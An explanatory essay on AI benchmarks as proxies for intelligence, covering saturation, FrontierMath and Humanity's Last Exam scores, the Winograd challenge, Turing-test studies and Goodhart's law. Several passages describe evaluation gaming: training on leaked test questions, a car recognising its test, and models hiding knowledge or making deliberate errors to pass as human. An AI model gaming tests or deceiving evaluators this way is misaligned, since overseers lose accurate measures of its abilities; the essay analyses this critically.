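# Benchmarks as proxies for intelligence

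## What a benchmark is and what it is taken to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The tasks may be school exam questions, software bugs to fix, or problems in research mathematics. Developers publish the scores when they release a new system, and many readers take a high score as a sign that the system is intelligent, though many people who then use the system do not find it intelligent.

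A benchmark score alone may not establish intelligence. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched a model called GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about that time, and perhaps to that model. General intelligence is a disputed term for competence across many kinds of task, including new ones. OpenAI had announced a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test, but the test's organisers said that such a score does not prove AGI, as Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

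### One question and what it stands for

Most of the systems in dispute are language models, which are programs that predict what comes next in a stretch of text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that its developers have trained further to answer requests. Developers train a language model by gradually adjusting a very large set of numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of text, called the training data, much of which comes from the web. The test data are questions that the developers should keep out of training, so that they are new to the model when it is tested. Researchers call it contamination when test questions, or close copies of them, get into the training data, because the model may then produce right answers by recall alone.

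In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, the science journalist Ananya gives an example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a 2011 benchmark. A storm has brought a tree down through the speaker's roof, and the speaker says, "Now, I have to get it removed." The task is to decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. The answer is the tree, but changing "removed" to "repaired" makes it the roof. Grammar alone can't determine the answer, because the two versions differ by only one word. People rely on knowing that fallen trees get removed and broken roofs get repaired, and the designers hoped that a machine would need the same knowledge.

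A few hundred questions of this kind, plus a rule that each correct noun earns a point, make up a benchmark. The metric, or score, is the share of correct answers. Common sense is the construct, the capacity that the test is meant to measure but that researchers cannot observe directly. They use the score as a proxy, a measurable substitute for it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading the score as a measure of common sense.

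In this case the support was weak. As Ananya explains, a model trained on a great deal of text has seen many more mentions of roofs being repaired than trees, so it can pick "roof" from frequency alone. In 2021 Yanai Elazar, now at the Allen Institute for AI, and his colleagues gave the language model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the sentences, which no person could be expected to answer. It still got at least 60 percent right, where guessing would get 50. RoBERTa is an old model, so the finding is limited evidence about current ones, but it does show that the wording of the questions was giving answers away. Elazar draws the severe conclusion that a good result on a dataset shows only that the model does well on that dataset.

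The choice of metric can also affect the result considerably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right when each answer was scored separately. When a model earned credit only for answering a group of closely related questions correctly every time, the same five averaged 85.8 percent.

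### The argument in four claims

The suspicion that benchmark scores flatter machines is really several suspicions, and it helps to write them out.

1. People choose a task as a test because humans who do it well need intelligence to do it.
2. Developers then optimise their systems for the task.
3. The score comes to exceed the capacity that it was supposed to indicate.
4. Without an agreed definition of intelligence, nobody can say by how much.

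A reader can accept or deny each of these claims separately. Someone might hold, for instance, that matching pronouns to nouns never required much intelligence even in people, so the choice of task was a mistake from the start, whatever developers did afterwards. Someone else might grant that companies train their models hard on mathematics but deny that the scores are inflated, since a student who crams for a mathematics exam usually learns some mathematics. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target, counts against this second view. But the law describes only a tendency, and evidence is needed to determine whether a given score still reflects the construct it is meant to measure.

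The claim about definitions is just as detachable. Ananya reports that AI researchers have no consensus on what machine intelligence is. One could agree with that and yet think that inflation can be estimated well enough without a definition, by giving a model fresh questions of the same kind and seeing how far the score drops. That would put a number on the loss for that kind of question, which is less than a number for intelligence. Nor would a definition end every quarrel. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, conclude that differing definitions of AGI account for some of the disagreement over when it will arrive, and that people with similar training who look at the same data still come to very different views. (Language models did the primary drafting of that study, from the research organisation RAND, and human researchers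 checked and revised it.)

People who think current systems are intelligent complain that critics show the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

### How the field came to judge itself by scores

AI had no shared benchmarks for its first thirty years. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the period from 1956 to 1987 as one of competing theories of intelligence with no common standard for choosing among them. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually treated as the start of the field, stated that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but did not specify how to judge progress. Funders, above all DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then pushed researchers towards well-specified tasks with clear scores. This led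 to the Common Task Framework, in which everyone works on the same dataset, the organisers hold back part of it for testing, and a program scores the results.

In 1987, DARPA's first benchmark for turning speech into text showed that the most advanced AI could not beat simple statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), this result helped bring on a long period in which AI attracted little money or interest. Interest revived in 2012, when an eight-layer neural network (a program made of layers of simple connected units) easily beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images. Researchers then found that larger networks with more data and computing power kept raising benchmark scores, and these scores became the main sign of progress.

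Lotfi and colleagues describe benchmarking as a pragmatic way around the old philosophical debates, because researchers could measure what systems do without settling what intelligence is. Benchmarking has therefore lacked an agreed definition of intelligence from the beginning. It let laboratories compare methods directly and let funders see what their money produced, but it also misled people at times. Around the turn of the century, researchers shifted their attention from neural networks to support vector machines, which did better on the benchmarks of the day. Neural networks are now the foundation of the field. Benchmarks are "the mistake that made machine learning", according to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on them.

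### How fast tests are used up

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recalls a test of grade-school word problems that OpenAI's researchers used about five years ago. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60 percent and the model scored 55, which delighted the researchers. By 2023, OpenAI's best model passed the test easily. Test makers have responded with much harder questions.

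#### FrontierMath Tier 4

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The leading models solved fewer than 2 percent of them. In July 2025 Epoch added a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4. The contributors, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into one question whose answer a computer can check. Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

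The best score at launch was about 5 percent, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini a few days later. The two figures differ by less than one problem, since Epoch scores models on the 48 problems it keeps private and 6.3 percent of those is three. GPT-5 Pro then solved six, or 13 percent. By January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15, or 31 percent, up from a previous best of 19 percent, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. When GPT-5.4 came out, all models together had solved 20 of the 48 at least once, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

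The task set changed after OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than anyone had expected. Epoch audited the whole collection, using two language models to flag suspect problems and mathematicians to check them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the new version, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the new set, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98. Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its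 launch.

The test itself caused some of the early failures, so it would be wrong to draw one smooth line from 5 to 97.6. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch fixed a marking fault in January 2026 that had denied five model versions credit for a problem they had solved. The log also records that in November 2025 Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model may process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, adds that the June correction raised scores for all the models but left their ranking largely unchanged.

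But the repairs cannot explain most of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, the other 31 were sound, and at launch all the models in all their attempts had solved only three problems between them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once over two runs, and five of them were among those 20, so for that model, at least, there was no sign that access had helped. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last of Astra's problems, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts and that this solution was quite close to his own.

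Epoch has already moved on to harder material. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 significant problems from the list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one. Sina reports that Astra has solved two.

#### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the company Scale AI launched Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) in January 2025, because leading models had reached or passed human level on the older academic tests. It covers more than 100 subjects, with tasks that include identifying Jason's maternal great-grandfather in Greek mythology and translating Palmyrene inscriptions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* describes a set of 2,700 questions, which the makers later cut to 2,500.

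Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that contributors made more than 70,000 attempts at a submission, and the team automatically rejected every question that models at the time could answer. Experts picked the final set from the roughly 13,000 that remained. This selection process partly explains the low scores at launch. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, with 8.3 percent; SciTechDaily's *Don’t Panic Yet* (2026) gives 4.1 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.7 for GPT-4o. By 12 February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4 percent, while human experts score around 90 in their own fields. The exam's makers had thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early.

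The February figure is best read as a minimum, because stronger models have come out since then. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' method page for its widely quoted index of model scores, now lists HLE among its "legacy" tests. The current index includes HLE-Diamond, whose scores do not continue the older HLE series. Scale AI said that success on HLE would show expert-level performance on closed questions with known answers, but "would not alone suggest" AGI.

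### How common saturation is

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high saturation in 15 and very high saturation in 14. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty and close to 0 when it is large. The "high" band begins at 0.7.

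The uncertainty depends on how many questions a test has. Akhtar and colleagues replaced that number with its square root to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, and the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best 90. Treated as 100 questions, the test has an uncertainty of about 4 points and an index of 0.78, so it counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions counted, the uncertainty is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the full count, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18 percent of them stayed in the same one of the five bands. The "nearly half" figure is therefore less reliable than the order of the benchmarks. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test would count as saturated even if its top five models all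 scored about 30 percent.

Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age is not statistically significant. Sarma and colleagues likewise write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Benchmarks with more questions were less likely to be saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

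Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. Scores crowded near the top may mean that the models have mastered the task, if the test is valid, or that the test is too small or too shallow to detect the remaining differences between them. The saturation index cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the scores and the size of the test.

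## Why success at a task was taken as a sign of intelligence

A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions sets some problems and judges by the answers. The teacher assumes, usually without saying so, that a pupil who did not understand fractions would get most of the problems wrong. AI researchers reasoned about machines in the same way, testing them on holding a conversation, playing chess and working out what pronouns refer to. Machines eventually managed all of these tasks, and researchers then had to ask whether the assumption had been true.

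### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game based on conversation. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the version that researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and has to pick out the person.

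In Turing's imitation game, typing hides the voice and body, and the questions can come from almost any field. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess position, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. He scripted a pause of 30 seconds before the answer to the sum, 105,621, which is 100 too small. He probably made this error on purpose, since he wrote later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes so that its accuracy did not give it away.

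Turing admitted that a machine might think quite differently from a person and lose the game for that reason. He called this objection very strong, but thought that if a machine did play well, the objection would not matter. He therefore treated success as sufficient evidence of thinking and failure as only weak evidence against it. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

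Five minutes of questioning is a short time to establish that something thinks, but Turing compared his imitation game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. A student who has written a line comparing someone to a summer's day may have to explain why a winter's day would not do, and it is hard to prepare for every question of that kind.

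In 1985 the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the premise behind this explicit. His "quick-probe assumption" was that anything that could win the imitation game could also do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. If that is right, an interrogator can test a few topics of their choice and infer ability on the rest. Dennett was defending a conversation in which the interrogator may raise any topic. The assumption is much less plausible for a fixed list of questions, because the machine's builders can prepare for those questions.

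### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, claimed in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a short essay on the history of AI, explains that chess was one of the answers when people asked what intelligent humans are good at. Chess also had a clear result, whereas it is hard to prove that someone who reads many books has understood them.

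Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Forty years later, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue searched an enormous tree of possible moves and replies and scored the positions at the ends of the branches, using rules its engineers had tuned for chess.

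Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1979 that winning at chess would take general intelligence. Roitblat (2025) writes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that programmers instead reduced chess to the much simpler problem of searching a tree of possible moves. John McCarthy, who named the field of AI, said that chess programs depend on the limited number of branches worth following at each move.

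Searching can reasonably be called a kind of thinking. Newell and Simon believed that people solve problems by search too, although people search selectively and consider far fewer possibilities. But Deep Blue had no ability outside chess, so its win refuted the idea that a machine able to beat the champion would have to be generally intelligent. People cannot examine millions of positions, so they have to rely on memory, planning and judgement when they play. Chess can therefore be a reasonable test of those abilities in people but a poor one in machines.

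### The Winograd schema challenge

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that most people play chess badly and are no less intelligent for it. The challenge instead tests the interpretation of pronouns, which almost everyone does without effort. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it, and Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped him develop it, also co-wrote the article about how the test failed.

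The original example comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". As with the tree and the roof, choosing between the two seems to require everyday knowledge, in this case about what councils fear and favour.

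Levesque designed the test to defeat simpler methods. The two sentences of each pair have different answers, and the examiner uses only one of them, picked at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gives the same answer for both sentences, so it is right about only one and scores 50 percent on average, no better than guessing. People score about 95 percent. The designers also excluded sentences in which one reading was obviously impossible, such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", since pills cannot be pregnant.

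The designers expected a system that passed to have a reasonable amount of common sense and to be able to act intelligently in the way that Turing had described. Kocijan and colleagues recall believing that a system with the knowledge to solve the schemas "would know even more" and could acquire more still. This is Dennett's assumption applied to a single type of question.

Others doubted it from the start. In February 2011 Hofstadter wrote to Davis that a prize would attract clever engineers, who would find tricks for this narrow problem without making progress on understanding. The computer scientist Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with enough resources could probably solve it.

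At the only competition, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems that the organisers had intended as a preliminary round. The best scored 58 percent. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another group had reached 90.1 percent. Both used language models already trained on a large amount of text, which they trained further on pronoun problems. Researchers had by then collected about 44,000 such problems, mostly from paid online workers, though many of the problems broke Levesque's rules.

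Researchers found that 37 of the 273 original sentences, including the one about the tree and the roof, were faulty because a system could solve them by simple word association. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the others would score only about 57 percent, so those sentences cannot explain a score of 90 percent. Elazar and his colleagues, who tried nonsensical versions on RoBERTa, also blamed lenient scoring and knowledge that the models had picked up from their training text. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these things.

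Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. Their main explanation is that they had confused a task with a method. People use common sense to interpret these pronouns, so the designers assumed that a machine would have to as well. They also admit that the sentences covered little of common sense, with almost nothing about what one person knows of another's beliefs, or about crafts and farming. A colleague suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their answers. The designers left this out because nobody knew how to mark an explanation, and they now think the omission may have hastened the challenge's defeat.

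In 2022 Kocijan and colleagues also saw little evidence that language models could reason with common sense consistently. The best models' scores on Kelly and colleagues' easy questions suggest that this judgement is out of date. But the verdict on the test does not depend on what later models can do, because the systems that beat it in 2019 had further training for this one kind of problem, and nobody had shown that they could use the same knowledge for anything else.

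### A machine that looks up every reply

Roitblat argues that this kind of failure is an error in logic. Even if an intelligent system will answer correctly, it doesn't follow that a system that answers correctly is intelligent, just as we can't tell from missing biscuits who took them. The conclusion may still be true, as *AI and its consequences for the written word* notes about people who infer intelligence from a chatbot's fluent prose, but it needs support from something besides the correct answers.

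In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far in this table and prints the next line. It would pass Turing's test, yet Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. Turing had thought that satisfactory answers to sustained questioning would rule out a machine that merely plays back a recording, but Block's table is large enough to supply such answers.

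The usual reply is that nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. Even if an interrogator could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, which is far too few, there would be 10¹²⁰ possible conversations after 40 turns. According to Dr. Dobb's, that is more than the number of atoms in the known universe. Any real machine that passes a long test must therefore produce its replies by a method that covers many conversations at once, and such a method is a better candidate for understanding.

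Block could accept all this, because he was attacking a behavioural definition of intelligence, and a single conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. But the size of the table matters when judging a real machine, because only a method that someone could actually use can explain a pass. The kind of test matters too. A table for the standard Winograd set needs just 273 entries, and contamination can put something close to that table into a model's training data.

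*Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) formalizes the idea that whether a system passes a test depends on who is judging it. The paper starts with a coin toss, which is random enough for someone watching with the naked eye, but not for someone with sensors and a computer that can calculate how the coin will land. Computer scientists call a source of numbers pseudorandom relative to an observer who cannot distinguish it from a truly random one. The paper treats intelligence in a similar way.

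In their framework a capability, μ, determines the acceptable answers to each question. An evaluator, e, asks a series of questions, can base each one on the earlier answers, and finally accepts or rejects what it has been talking to. The evaluator's power to tell a model, g, from the real capability is

dist(g, μ) = |Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]|.

An evaluator cannot distinguish a model from the real capability if its acceptance rates for the two differ by no more than a chosen threshold, ε. Suppose ε is 0.05 and an evaluator accepts the real capability 98 percent of the time and the model 95 percent. The difference is 0.03, so the model passes. A second evaluator that asks follow-up questions might also accept the real capability 98 percent of the time but the model only 40 percent. The difference is then 0.58, so the model fails with the second evaluator, although its pass with the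 first is still correct.

Murty and colleagues think of intelligence as the ability to learn capabilities, so their full definition applies to the learning system that produces the model. The system receives a limited number of examples of a capability, and the evaluator is trained on separate examples of that capability. The system is pseudointelligent, relative to that kind of evaluator and a stated set of capabilities, if the evaluator fails to distinguish the resulting model from the real capability with probability at least 1 − δ for each capability in the set, where δ is a small allowance for bad luck. Block's machine would generally fail this test, because a table filled from a limited number of examples has no reply to anything outside them. It could pass only if someone had built in the other replies beforehand.

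A fixed benchmark is a very simple evaluator in this framework. It stores some examples, presents one at random, and accepts the model if the answer matches. Murty and colleagues infer that developers who put more resources into models should also put more into evaluators. But they do not prove how many examples an evaluator needs. The definition also cannot determine which evaluator is good enough, so two people could agree about which evaluators a model can fool and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

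### The inference in numbers

Even if passing a test cannot prove that a system has a capacity, it can make the capacity more likely. How much more likely depends on how often systems without the capacity would pass. The following numbers are invented.

Imagine 1,000 systems, of which 100 have the capacity in question, so the starting probability is 10 percent. A system with the capacity passes the test with probability 0.9, and one without it passes with probability 0.01. Then 90 of the 100 capable systems pass, along with 9 of the other 900. Of the 99 that pass, 90 have the capacity, which is about 91 percent. In symbols, with C for having the capacity,

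P(C | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.91.

Now suppose someone discovers a method that lets systems without the capacity pass 60 percent of the time. Capable systems still produce 90 passes, but the others now produce 540, so only about 14 percent of the 630 passes come from capable systems. The test is the same, but a pass has gone from strong evidence to very weak evidence, raising the probability that a system has the capacity only from the original 10 percent to about 14.

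People may reasonably lower their opinion of a test after a machine passes it. Deep Blue's engineers could explain how it won, and nothing in the explanation required abilities outside chess. Someone who had expected only a generally intelligent machine to win learned that they had badly underestimated the chance of a machine winning without general intelligence. The corresponding estimate for people can stay the same, because they cannot use Deep Blue's method.

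Someone who was confident in the 0.01, and who has learned nothing new about how a system could pass without the capacity, should accept the 91 percent. Raising the 0.01 only because a machine has passed and the conclusion is unwelcome would be unreasonable, and an example of the AI effect.

Many real cases lie in between, because people are unsure from the start how easily a system without the capacity could pass the test. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the probability of such a pass is 0.01 and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.6. The average is 0.128, and after a pass the probability that the tested system has the capacity is about 44 percent. The probability that the test is easy to pass without the capacity also rises, from 20 to about 61 percent. So a pass can reasonably increase the person's confidence in the system while reducing their confidence in the test,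 even if nobody yet knows how the system passed.

The doubt has to come before the result, though, as Hofstadter's did when he wrote to Davis eight years before the challenge was met. It should also lead to a prediction. A system that passed by a method that works only for this test should do badly on similar tasks. If it does well on those too, the doubt should shrink.

### Language models in Turing's test

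Language models have now passed Turing's test under controlled conditions. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports an earlier, simpler experiment in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, real people 67 percent, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22 percent.

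The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen then ran the three-party version, which is harder for a machine because the interrogator compares it directly with a person. They first released the study in 2025 and published the peer-reviewed version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in 2026. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The researchers gave some models only background information and a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also told others to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

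The analysis covered 1,023 games. The "win rate" is the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI system to be the human, so guessing would produce a win rate of 50 percent.

| System | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with the character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic instruction | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instruction | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
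| GPT-4o, basic instruction | 21% |

Interrogators thus picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real person when the model played the character. ELIZA's low result shows that they were not simply guessing. In a later experiment with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. Even when GPT-4.5 had only the basic instruction, interrogators chose correctly just 64 percent of the time. That meets Turing's prediction of no more than 70 percent, though about 25 years later than he expected.

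Jones and Bergen claim that these models pass the test, and that needing the character instruction does not disqualify them. They argue that every AI system needs some kind of programming, and that a model with no instructions would fail trivially by saying it was an AI. They also deny that the models won by superficial tricks alone, because to reach 50 percent a machine has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. But they concede that those people, who had no coaching, might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

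Their claim about intelligence is much more cautious, and the results justify this. The character instruction gave GPT-4.5 a manner of speaking but no extra reasoning ability, yet it doubled the model's win rate. GPT-4o, which can answer questions on many subjects, did no better than ELIZA. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic.

Few interrogators asked the kinds of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. When they explained their choices, they most often mentioned writing style. One of the more accurate reasons for judging a witness to be human was that it did not know something an AI would know. To win, a model therefore has to hide some of its knowledge, much as Turing's imagined machine got its sum wrong.

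Jones and Bergen therefore interpret the Turing test as a measure of humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and differs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. They suggest that in 1950 a lack of intelligence looked like the main obstacle to passing for human. Computers have since become good at arithmetic and chess, and people now look for other differences. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that this isn't the mathematical and logical intelligence he thinks Turing was imagining. He and Jones still consider the test useful alongside fixed benchmarks, because an interrogator can ask follow-up questions and probe weaknesses.

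## How optimising a proxy separates it from its target

Hofstadter expected a prize for Winograd schemas to attract people who would find tricks for that one problem. Economists and social scientists had already encountered the same difficulty with money supply figures and school tests. A score that is a fair guide to a capacity can become a poor one once people start trying to raise the score. How poor depends on how they raise it and on what affects it besides the capacity.

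### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about attempts to steer the economy by controlling the money supply. He observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*). Suppose that for years prices have risen faster whenever the money supply grew faster. If a central bank then restricts the money supply to hold down prices, banks and their customers find other ways to lend and borrow, and the old relation breaks down without anyone cheating.

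The social scientist Donald Campbell wrote in the same decade that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is supposed to monitor. He thought school tests, for example, could be good indicators under ordinary teaching, but that they lost this value when high scores became the goal, and that the teaching suffered too. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) thinks Campbell probably noticed the problem first. He distinguishes Campbell's point, that people exploit a measure, from Goodhart's, that an inference about a system fails when the rules change.

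The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from a 1997 article on the use of indicators to judge universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader than Goodhart's, and it states as a rule what he described only as a tendency. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* draws on her article to argue that researchers whose jobs depend on publication and citation counts change what they do and may also change their idea of what good research is, so the target can move towards the measure.

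### Four ways to lose the connection

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms that can each affect a benchmark: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Chance alone can produce the regressional variant. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model, gives each the same 500 questions, and releases the one with the highest score, that version is probably better than most of the others, but it was probably also luckier. Its score on a second test of the same kind would therefore be lower on average.

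In the extremal variant, a relation that holds over the usual range fails outside it. In Manheim's example, taller people are generally better at basketball, but very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones, so the best players are unlikely to be the tallest people. Similarly, people who do better in a professional exam may tend to be better at the profession. But a language model can outscore all of them after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and we can't learn what such a score means from the records of human candidates.

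The causal variant arises when people raise a score in ways that do not affect the capacity it is meant to measure. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. The students then ask more questions without learning more, and may learn less if the questions waste time. Some benchmarks use a language model to mark the answers, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites evidence that such judges favour longer ones. If strong models happen to write longer answers, a developer could raise a weak model's score by training it to write at length, without improving its reasoning.

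In the adversarial variant, someone has a different goal and knows how the measure works. *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Similarly, a company could train its model on the test questions to top a ranking.

These problems also need different remedies. Testing the chosen model again on new questions corrects for luck, but it won't help if the model scores well because the judge favours long answers. Manheim suggests making deliberate manipulation harder by keeping a metric secret, picking one at random, using several different ones, or choosing it after the work is finished. He acknowledges that secrecy raises problems of fairness and transparency.

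### The regressional case in numbers

Suppose that a system's score is its capacity plus an error, where the error is everything else that affects the score. Capacity and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with a mean of zero. A capacity of zero is therefore average. Variance measures how widely values are spread. For a system with a given score,

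expected capacity = score × var(capacity) / (var(capacity) + var(error)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in capacity. If that share is 80 percent, then on average capacity accounts for 80 percent of any particular score, and error accounts for the rest.

Let the variance of capacity be 1 and consider a system that scores 3. If the error variance is 0.25, capacity accounts for 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the variance in scores, and the system's expected capacity is 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. If optimisation raises the error variance to 4, that fraction falls to 1/5, or 0.2, and the expected capacity falls to 0.6. Scores of 3 or more also become more common, rising from about one system in 270 to one in 11.

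A higher score still indicates a higher expected capacity in both cases, so someone choosing a system on the score alone should still pick the top one, although they should expect less of it. The formula doesn't explain why the error variance rose. One possible reason is that some developers trained for the test much harder than others, which would spread the scores out without a matching spread in capacity.

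If all developers had trained for the test equally hard, they would have raised the average error instead. If the average error rises from 0 to 1 while its variance stays at 0.25, a score of 3 implies an expected capacity of (3 − 1) × 0.8, or 1.6. The scores are inflated, but they rank the systems as well as before. If the training also raised the average capacity from 0 to 1, as we hope cramming for a mathematics exam does for students, the expected capacity would be 1.8.

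### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. When errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score may be more likely to come from one very large error than from high capacity.

To see this, keep the capacity variance at 1 and the error variance at 0.25 for 99 systems in every 100. For the remaining one, set the error variance at 25, because something such as a marking fault or a leaked set of questions has thrown its score far off. Nobody knows which system it is. The expected capacities are:

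| Score | All errors small | One system in 100 with a large error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
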